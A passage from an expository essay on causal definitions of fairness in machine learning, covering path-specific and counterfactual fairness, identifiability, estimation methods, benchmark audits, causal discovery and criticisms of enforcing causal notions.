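A version with 30 applicants makes the split clearer. The survey's totals for this version do not follow from its table, but the slides *Causality for Fairness and Explainability*, by Makhlouf, Binkyte-Sadauskiene and colleagues, give hiring rates of 7/15 for women and 8/15 for men. Yet women are hired at higher rates in both kinds of job, with 3/10 against 1/5 in flexible jobs and 4/5 against 7/10 in the others. If job type is a mediator, the direct effect of being a woman is +1/10, and the indirect effect, through applying for jobs that are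 harder to get, is −1/6. These add up to −1/15, the observed gap.

So a causal analysis divides the observed gap into parts, both here and at Berkeley, where department is also a mediator. It does not show that the gap was an illusion, and someone still has to decide which parts are unfair.

### Paths from the attribute to the decision

The *natural direct effect* isolates the part that does not pass through any mediator. Write Z(a₀) for the values the mediators would take if A were a₀:

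NDE = P(Ŷ(a₁, Z(a₀))=1) − P(Ŷ(a₀)=1)

The *natural direct effect* compares the same people as women and as men, in both cases with the education, hobbies and so on that they would have had as men. The *natural indirect effect* instead keeps A at a₀ and gives the mediators the values they would take under a₁. It combines influences that people may judge very differently. In another hiring example, gender affects both education, which the authors accept as an explaining variable, and hobbies, which they treat as a proxy for gender.

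A *path-specific effect* lets the auditor choose. If π is the set of paths that count as unfair, A takes the value a₁ along those paths and a₀ along all others:

PSE = P(Ŷ(a₁ along π, a₀ elsewhere)=1) − P(Ŷ(a₀)=1)

In the hiring example, π contains the direct path and the path through hobbies. Of 12 applicants, 8 would get the job under that mixture and 9 would if all were men, so the effect is −1/12.

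*Counterfactual effects* measure direct and indirect effects within one group and add a *spurious effect*, the part of a gap that comes from confounders. These effects together explain the equal firing rates above. If teachers with weak classes had been given strong ones, their firing rate would have been 0.0295, so having a weak class raises their risk by 0.0285. But they mostly work in low-income areas, where the system fires fewer people, and this lowers their risk relative to the other teachers by the same amount.

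The *non-discrimination criterion* tests for direct discrimination without using counterfactuals. The auditor compares groups within every combination of values of the variables that block the indirect paths, and accepts only differences below a chosen threshold.

The two graph-based notions differ in what they presume about a variable that nobody has classified. Under *no unresolved discrimination*, every path from A to the decision must pass through an explaining variable, so an unclassified mediator counts against the system. *No proxy discrimination* requires only that setting a named proxy to different values leave decisions unchanged:

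P(Ŷ=1 ∣ do(R=r)) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ do(R=r′)) for all values r and r′ of the proxy R

Here an unclassified mediator is harmless. A company that wants to pass an audit would presumably prefer this notion.

*Interventional fairness* is much stricter. Changing A must make no difference to the acceptance rate, whichever other variables one fixes and at whatever values. The 24 applicants meet this condition when no other variable is fixed, but not when the job type is fixed as non-flexible. *Justifiable fairness* requires equal acceptance rates only when the fixed variables include all the explaining ones. For instance, with education fixed, gender must not affect hiring, either directly or through hobbies.

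### Individuals, errors and effort

Decisions can favour women on average and still disadvantage a particular woman. The survey invents a counterfactual decision for each of the 24 applicants. Applicant 3 is a woman who doesn't get the job but would have got it as a man, so her *individual treatment effect* is 0 − 1 = −1.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires that such changes make no difference for anyone. It comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva. For people with any recorded features x, the formula is

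P(Ŷ(a₁)=y ∣ X=x, A=a₀) = P(Ŷ(a₀)=y ∣ X=x, A=a₀) for every decision y

together with the same condition for people who are in fact in group a₁. The features x describe the actual person. In the counterfactual world they may change too, because A may have influenced them.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives an example with a disability that makes studying harder. Two candidates have the same exam score, but only one has the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's score, the disabled candidate would have scored at least as well without it, and the other candidate would have scored no better with it. A predictor that rises with both the actual and the counterfactual score therefore ranks the disabled candidate at least as high as the other.

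*Individual equalized counterfactual odds* also requires the true outcome to be the same in both worlds. *Individual direct discrimination* avoids counterfactuals by finding the most similar people in each group and comparing their acceptance rates, typically with a tolerance of 5 per cent. Similarity depends only on direct causes of the decision, each weighted by the size of its effect. The authors find this way of measuring similarity needlessly complex.

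*Counterfactual error rates* split the gap that equalized odds measures into direct, indirect and spurious effects, so that an auditor can see where it comes from. *Equality of effort* concerns a variable that people can change, such as education. It requires the lowest level that gives a chosen chance of success to be the same for both groups. The condition would fail if women needed a master's degree for the chance that men get with a bachelor's. The authors object that a single variable rarely captures the difference between groups.

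### Can one intervene on gender or race?

Nearly all of these notions involve setting a person's gender or race to another value, and some scholars doubt that this makes sense. The oldest objection is that no experimenter can make such a change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework the authors mostly use, also allows hypothetical interventions. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives Pearl's example of the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it.

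Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't work like this. They give the analogy of a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. But going to Mass is part of being Catholic, not an effect of it, much as hydrogen is part of water.

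Pearl's graph of the Berkeley case has an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the reputation of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in our society. If so, there is no "sex on its own" with an effect separate from such things. Kohler-Hausmann had already concluded in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that measuring a causal effect cannot by itself detect discrimination. Calling an act discriminatory partly means judging it wrong, which requires a moral theory of what people owe each other.

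The objection applies directly to the survey. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that estimating causal effects requires that the treatment have only one version. They consider this requirement typically satisfied in fairness problems because gender and race are intrinsic attributes, a claim that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

The most popular reply treats the perception of race, rather than race itself, as the cause. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a CV. In a well-known 2004 experiment, CVs with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding ones. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) also discusses this experiment.

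Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving someone's race often involves forming other beliefs about that person. A prosecutor who sees that a defendant is Black may also assume that the defendant is poor. If that assumption is part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for poverty removes part of the effect under study. Controlling for poverty can be justified if the researcher thinks acting on poverty is not racial discrimination, but that is a moral view that doesn't come from the statistics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend moral assumptions like this one, but they don't conclude that testing for discrimination is impossible.

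Mossé and colleagues try to keep race itself as a cause by comparing it to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson and also because it is red. These explanations are compatible, since red is a coarser description of the same colour. Changing the colour from red to blue requires changing the shade, and if every blue shade has the same effect, the coarser description works as a cause. In their model, race is likewise a coarse description of many social and natural features, and changing race means changing some of those features.

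This seems to me the best of the replies, but different ways of changing the features may have different effects on the decision, so the modeller has to say which change is relevant. Mossé and colleagues accept this and say that the choice involves moral judgement. An auditor who uses the survey's notions therefore needs data, a causal graph and a statement of what belongs to gender or race. That statement is needed least for a direct effect in software, where the auditor can change the recorded gender and run the program again. It is needed most for total effects and counterfactual fairness, which require a view of what the person's whole life would have been like.

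### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the elaborate counterfactual condition adds little to equal acceptance rates, a condition known as demographic parity or statistical parity. They offer a proof in each direction.

The second survey derives parity from counterfactual fairness by assuming that people's unobserved background characteristics are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. If changing the attribute never changes anyone's chances of acceptance, and the two groups have the same mix of backgrounds, then the groups have the same acceptance rate. Silva agrees with this conclusion for the simplest causal graph, but it may not hold when the predictor uses a variable related to the attribute through a confounder.

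To get from parity to counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor with equal rates and declare its output to be the person's background characteristic. A second predictor then repeats that characteristic. Since the characteristic doesn't depend on the attribute, changing the attribute doesn't change the second predictor's output, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair.

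Silva, who helped to invent counterfactual fairness, rejects this step because a causal model is supposed to describe the world, and an analyst can't make a score into a cause by calling it one. In Silva's counterexample, the predictor is a person's test result, standardised within each group so that parity holds. What that person would have scored in the other group depends on how actual and counterfactual scores correlate, which can't be determined from the data. In an extreme case, half of each group passes a test, an employer accepts everyone who passes, and each person would have had the opposite result in the other group. Acceptance rates are then equal, but every decision depends on the attribute.

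I think Silva is right about the theorem as a claim about the world. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and they cite an earlier proof that parity is not enough when someone else has specified it. So their result is weaker than their title. It still exposes a practical weakness, because Silva also shows that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but differ on whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. An auditor therefore can't settle the question by collecting more data.

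Both sides accept that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley case when there is no confounding. Unequal overall admission rates would then violate counterfactual fairness even if no department treated women any differently from men. Simpson's paradox was one of the authors' reasons for moving away from statistical parity, and counterfactual fairness has the same problem. An auditor who regards the choice of department as legitimate needs a direct or path-specific notion.

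## When causal definitions can be computed, and how to choose among them

An auditor who has chosen a direct or path-specific notion may still be unable to use it. Nearly all causal notions refer to quantities that nobody records, such as the decision a woman would have received if she were a man. An experiment could measure some of them, but nobody can assign gender at random, and the men and women in existing records differ in other ways too. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* describes three ways to compute causal quantities from observational data.

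### Identification from a causal graph

A causal quantity is identifiable if the causal graph and the observed data together fix its value. The most common way to compute such a quantity is the back-door formula. It requires a set C of recorded variables that blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between A and the decision that begins with an arrow into A. A must not influence any variable in C.

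P(Ŷ=1 ∣ do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(Ŷ=1 ∣ A=a, C=c) × P(C=c)

This is how the authors got the figures for the fired teachers, with the neighbourhood as C.

Suppose nobody had recorded the neighbourhoods. An auditor would see only that half of the classes are weak and that the system fires 5.8 per cent of teachers whether or not their class is weak. The invented system produces these figures and has a total effect of about 0.086. A system that fired 5.8 per cent of teachers at random would produce the same figures with a total effect of zero. The auditor could not distinguish the two systems, however much of this data they had. The graph here, with an arrow from A to the decision and a hidden confounder of both, is called the bow graph. It is the simplest graph in which identification fails.

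*Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2022) illustrates the problem with another pair of models, but the example doesn't quite work. The two models need to produce identical data, but the share of teachers who have a weak class and lose their job is 0.0790 in one and 0.0798 in the other. More importantly, the firing rate would be 0.135 in one model and 0.125 in the other whether every class were weak or every class were strong. The total effect is therefore zero in both models, so the example cannot show that the total effect is unidentifiable, though that conclusion is true.

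Makhlouf and colleagues note that it may still be possible to bound an effect that can't be identified. For the bow graph, the bounds are nearly useless. Half of the teachers never had a weak class, and anywhere from none to all of them might have lost their jobs if they had. Without data on the neighbourhoods, the total effect could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

A mediator sometimes rescues the calculation. The front-door formula works despite a hidden confounder of A and the decision, provided that a recorded mediator M carries the whole effect of A and has no hidden confounder with A or with the decision:

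P(Ŷ=1 ∣ do(A=a)) = Σ_m P(M=m ∣ A=a) × Σ_a′ P(Ŷ=1 ∣ M=m, A=a′) × P(A=a′)

The first condition is awkward in fairness cases because it requires M to carry the whole effect. The auditor therefore has to assume that direct discrimination, which most audits are meant to detect, is absent.

### Simulation from a full causal model

The second approach is to assume more, namely equations for every arrow and a distribution for the hidden variables. The auditor can then compute a counterfactual for any individual in three steps. *Abduction* infers the person's hidden characteristics from the record, *action* changes the sensitive attribute, and *prediction* runs the equations again. Suppose that, in the model, a test score equals a student's knowledge plus five points for members of the privileged group. If a student from the other group scores 60, abduction gives a knowledge level of 60, action moves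 the student to the privileged group, and prediction gives a score of 65. The auditor then checks whether the system treats 60 and 65 alike.

Following Kusner and colleagues, the authors applied this method to 21,790 American law students. They trained an ordinary model to predict first-year grades and compared its predictions for the actual students with those for their counterfactual versions. The predictions favoured white students, most strongly over Black students. They did the same with the crime data on US communities. The gap was again largest between white and Black, while the comparisons of white with Hispanic and Asian looked fair.

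Each of these models has a single hidden variable, interpreted as knowledge for the students and as an individual's "criminality" for the crime data. The second interpretation is strange because the records describe communities, not individuals, and it is unclear what changing the race of a town would mean. The results also depend on equations that cannot be fully checked against the data. Silva showed that two models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply different conclusions about counterfactual fairness.

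### Weighting, matching and stratification

The third approach, *weighting*, comes from the statistics of medical treatments. It counts each person by the inverse of the probability that someone with the same covariates (the other variables taken into account) belongs to that person's group. Among the survey's 24 job applicants, women make up two thirds of those who want flexible jobs, so each woman in that group counts as 3/2 people and each man as 3. The weights are swapped for those who want non-flexible jobs. The weighted hiring rates are 12/24 for women and 9/24 for men, a difference of 0.125.

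Makhlouf and colleagues report 0.25 for this estimator and 0.125 for a normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights. This must be a slip. The weights add up to 24 in each group, so both versions give 0.125. (It is still the direct effect, not the total one.)

*Matching* compares each person with similar people in the other group. *Stratification* calculates the gap within each subgroup and averages the gaps in proportion to subgroup size, which amounts to the back-door formula. *Doubly robust* estimation combines weights with a model of the outcome, and remains valid if only one of the two is wrong.

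These methods all compute an identifiable quantity from a limited sample, and they all assume that there is no hidden confounder. They also assume that each kind of person occurs in both groups and that one person's group doesn't affect another person's result. That last assumption fails whenever an employer has a fixed number of places, since hiring one applicant then means rejecting another.

### The ladder

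Palamidessi and her coauthors place each notion on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to show how hard the notion is to compute. The rungs, from bottom to top, are observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their ranking leaves out equality of effort and the notions defined only in the medical-treatment framework.

| Rung | Notions | Computable if there are no hidden confounders? |
|---|---|---|
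| Observation | Statistical parity | Always, and also with hidden confounders |
| Between observation and intervention | No unresolved discrimination; non-discrimination criterion | Yes, given the graph |
| Intervention | Total effect; no proxy discrimination; interventional fairness; justifiable fairness; individual direct discrimination | Always |
| Counterfactual | Effect on the treated; natural direct and indirect effects; counterfactual effects | Always |
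| Counterfactual | Path-specific effect; counterfactual fairness | Only for some graphs |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual error rates; individual equalized counterfactual odds | Only under further conditions |

The non-discrimination criterion also has a practical problem, because it requires checking every combination of values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

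A counterfactual definition can still have a simple formula. If nothing confounds the sensitive attribute and there are no hidden confounders elsewhere, the natural direct effect is

NDE = Σ_z [P(Ŷ=1 ∣ a₁, z) − P(Ŷ=1 ∣ a₀, z)] × P(z ∣ a₀)

where z runs over the values of the mediators. Carey and Wu put direct, indirect and path-specific fairness on the same rung as the total effect, probably because they classify notions by how one computes them and not by how one defines them.

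A path-specific effect cannot be computed from data when an unfair path and a fair one divide after passing through the same variable. Suppose gender influences which degree people take, and the degree affects hiring both directly, which the auditor considers fair, and through the contacts people make at college, which the auditor considers unfair. To isolate the unfair path, one has to work out each candidate's contacts using the degree she would have taken as a woman, while the employer judges her CV using the degree she would have taken as a man. No real person has both, so the data cannot show what would happen. Such a variable is called a *recanting witness* because it has to take two different values for the same person.

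Counterfactual fairness can't be computed from the data when the recorded features include a mediator, such as a test score that gender has influenced. As in Silva's counterexample, the data don't show how a person's actual score is related to their counterfactual one. Most useful features of a person are probably mediators of this kind, so this problem affects a large share of real cases.

The trouble with counterfactual error rates comes from looking only at people with the same true outcome. Say people repay loans either because they earn a lot or because they are careful with money. Among those who repaid, the low earners will mostly be careful, even if income and care are unrelated in the population. Selecting on the outcome creates a link between its causes that acts like a hidden confounder. Individual equalized counterfactual odds has the same problem.

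*PC-Fairness* (2019), by Yongkai Wu and colleagues, calls identifiability a "critical barrier" to real applications. The ladder supports this. With hidden confounders, even the total effect is no longer guaranteed to be identifiable, and the conditions for identifying the counterfactual notions rarely hold.

### Four benchmark data sets

The experiments used seven estimators on four public data sets. Four of the seven (weighting, matching, doubly robust and stratification) estimate the total effect. The other three fit models of the outcome with and without the mediators, and estimate total, direct and indirect effects.

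| Data set | Records | Sensitive attribute | Covariates | Mediators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Race | Age, unemployment | Poverty, divorce | High violent crime |
| COMPAS | 5,915 | Race | Age, gender | Prior offences | Reoffending |
| German credit | 1,000 | Gender and marital status | Age | Length of employment | Default |
| Berkeley | 4,526 | Gender | Department | Department | Admission |

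In the first three data sets, the raw gap between groups was larger than the causal estimates, except that matching on the German data reversed the sign and gave −0.167, a gap against men. The other three estimators aimed at the same quantity with the same single covariate, so the reversal probably comes from the matching method and not from the bank. Weighting made the groups more alike. For instance, the difference in unemployment between the groups of communities fell from 0.68 to 0.078 standard deviations.

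The connection between these numbers and fair decisions is less clear, because the outcomes in the first three data sets are crime, reoffending and default, not decisions by a lender or a court. An effect of race on recorded reoffending could come from poverty or from where the police patrol. It may well be unjust, but it isn't discrimination by COMPAS, because the outcome here is not the COMPAS score.

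Berkeley is the only one of the four where the outcome is a decision. The raw gap was −0.14 against women, wider than the gap for the whole university because these records cover only the six largest departments. The matching estimate and the direct effect were zero, and the other causal estimates favoured women. The authors take this as confirmation of Simpson's paradox.

However, they entered department as both a covariate and a mediator. Department is only a mediator, like job type among the 24 applicants, so it should not be adjusted for in the back-door formula. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023), which Palamidessi and Zhioua co-wrote, correctly sets the total effect in such a graph equal to the raw gap, which is −0.14 at Berkeley.

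The adjusted estimates therefore measure a direct effect. The estimator also cannot detect the indirect effect, because the only indirect path in this analysis runs through department, which is already held fixed as a covariate. The study supports the conclusion that the departments did not favour men among their own applicants, but not that gender had no effect on admission.

### Six criteria and a second guide

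The second survey also has a decision diagram, which is simpler than the first survey's. Its recommendation depends on six features of the case: whether there is confounding, there is an explaining variable, intersectionality is likely, masking is likely, the hidden background variables are known, and the recorded outcome is reliable.

| Situation | Recommended notion |
|---|---|
| No confounding and no explaining variable | Statistical parity |
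| Masking or intersectionality likely, with an explaining variable | Individual direct discrimination |
| Masking or intersectionality likely, with known background variables | Counterfactual fairness, or individual equalized counterfactual odds if the outcome is reliable |
| Neither likely, no explaining variable | Total effect or interventional fairness |
| Neither likely, with an explaining variable | The remaining group notions, such as direct and path-specific effects |

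The last row has two exceptions. The non-discrimination criterion misleads if there are hidden confounders, and counterfactual error rates need a reliable outcome.

According to the first row, causal inference is unnecessary if nothing confounds the attribute and no explaining variable justifies part of the gap. This is a notable concession in a survey that argues for causality. It probably covers more cases than the survey suggests, because hardly anything in a typical data set can influence a person's sex. Confounding is more plausible for other attributes. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* has an invented example in which education influences both religious belief and hiring. For gender, the choice between statistical parity and a causal notion depends mostly on whether some variable, such as department or job type, counts as a legitimate explanation.

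For an auditor who suspects an employer of hiding discrimination, the guide recommends three individual notions, but two of them are among the hardest to compute. The third, individual direct discrimination, is on the ladder's intervention rung and is more realistic. The guide doesn't cover identifiability, so its users have to check afterwards whether the notion they chose is identifiable.

### When nobody knows the graph

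The discussion so far has assumed that the causal graph is known. The survey ends by noting that most of its notions depend on having one, and leaves the problem of obtaining it to future work. Binkytė and colleagues addressed this problem by running algorithms that infer a graph from data, then measuring discrimination with each inferred graph.

The researchers used several types of algorithm. PC and FCI test which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed, and FCI also allows for hidden confounders. GES scores whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. SBCN was designed for discrimination research. The researchers supplied only a rough order in time as background knowledge. Where an algorithm left the direction of an arrow open, they tried every permissible direction and reported the range of results.

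On artificial data with a known graph of seven arrows, the algorithms PC, FCI and GES each got four directions right and left three undetermined. More data would not have determined those three, because graphs with some of them reversed can produce the same data. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the random noise was uniform but failed when the noise followed a bell curve.

The estimates varied more on the real data. On COMPAS, the total effect of race ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the graph. The PC and FCI graphs had a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while the GES and SBCN graphs did not. The study treats any direct effect as discriminatory, so whether it finds direct discrimination here depends on the choice of algorithm. Reversing a single arrow between race and age changed indirect discrimination from 0.096, against non-white defendants, to −0.064, in their favour.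 On the Adult data set, which has 32,561 records on people's incomes, indirect discrimination against women ranged from −0.003 to 0.184 under the PC and FCI graphs.

Part of this spread comes from graphs that no expert would accept, in which age causes race or race causes age. If the two are related among defendants, the reason is who gets arrested or the make-up of the population. The disagreement about the direct arrow is more worrying because common sense can't settle it.

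Two later projects, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) and *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), use large language models to find the causal graph, and both cite the survey and Binkytė's study. A language model should at least rule out age as a cause of race. But its answers about what gender and race influence come from what people have written, which may contain the prejudices under investigation.

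In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim propose a *Standard Fairness Model* that lets an auditor work with less of the causal graph. It sorts variables other than the sensitive attribute and the outcome into confounders and mediators, and ignores the arrows within each set. It also allows the sensitive attribute and the confounders to be related without either causing the other, which suits race and age in COMPAS. If age and sex are both treated as confounders, as in the graph that gave Binkytė and colleagues their lowest figure, race accounts for 0.050 of the raw gap of 0.125. The remaining 0.075 reflects differences in age and sex between the groups.

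Plečko and Bareinboim start from the law when advising how to choose a notion. They link disparate treatment to direct effects, and disparate impact to indirect and spurious ones, and then ask which variables an organisation may use out of business necessity. Makhlouf and colleagues instead put indirect effects under disparate treatment. Plečko and Bareinboim's version seems closer to American law, where a neutral education requirement that excludes more women is a standard example of disparate impact. They also show that training a system to have no raw gap almost never makes it fair by causal measures. In the example of the fired teachers, there was no raw gap because a direct effect and a spurious one of equal size cancelled out.

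### The case against enforcing causal notions

Requiring a causal effect to be zero, rather than only measuring it, can lead to worse decisions. Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that decision policies satisfying the common causal notions of fairness are almost always inferior in a strong sense. In college admissions, for example, there would be another policy that everyone who values academic preparation and diversity would prefer, whatever weight they give to each. Under one prominent notion, the college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of their qualifications.

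Counterfactual fairness shows how the second result can arise. Suppose a college decides admissions by test score and group, and nobody can say exactly what a given student would have scored in the other group. Counterfactual fairness then requires the student's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores the student might have had in that group. For the students with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every one of those possible scores carries the same chance. The same reasoning applies to the students who actually have those scores, and so on, until every student must have the same chance of admission.

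A college can avoid this problem if belonging to a group lowers every member's score by the same five points, because each score then has exactly one counterpart and the college can add the points back. It can also avoid the problem by declaring the test score an explaining variable and forbidding only the direct effect of group membership. The more general result is harder to avoid, but it concerns people who judge a policy only by which students it admits. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision could accept a less prepared or less diverse class to prevent that. The result also concerns policies that must satisfy a notion exactly, so it isn't an objection to auditors using the same notion to find out where a gap comes from.
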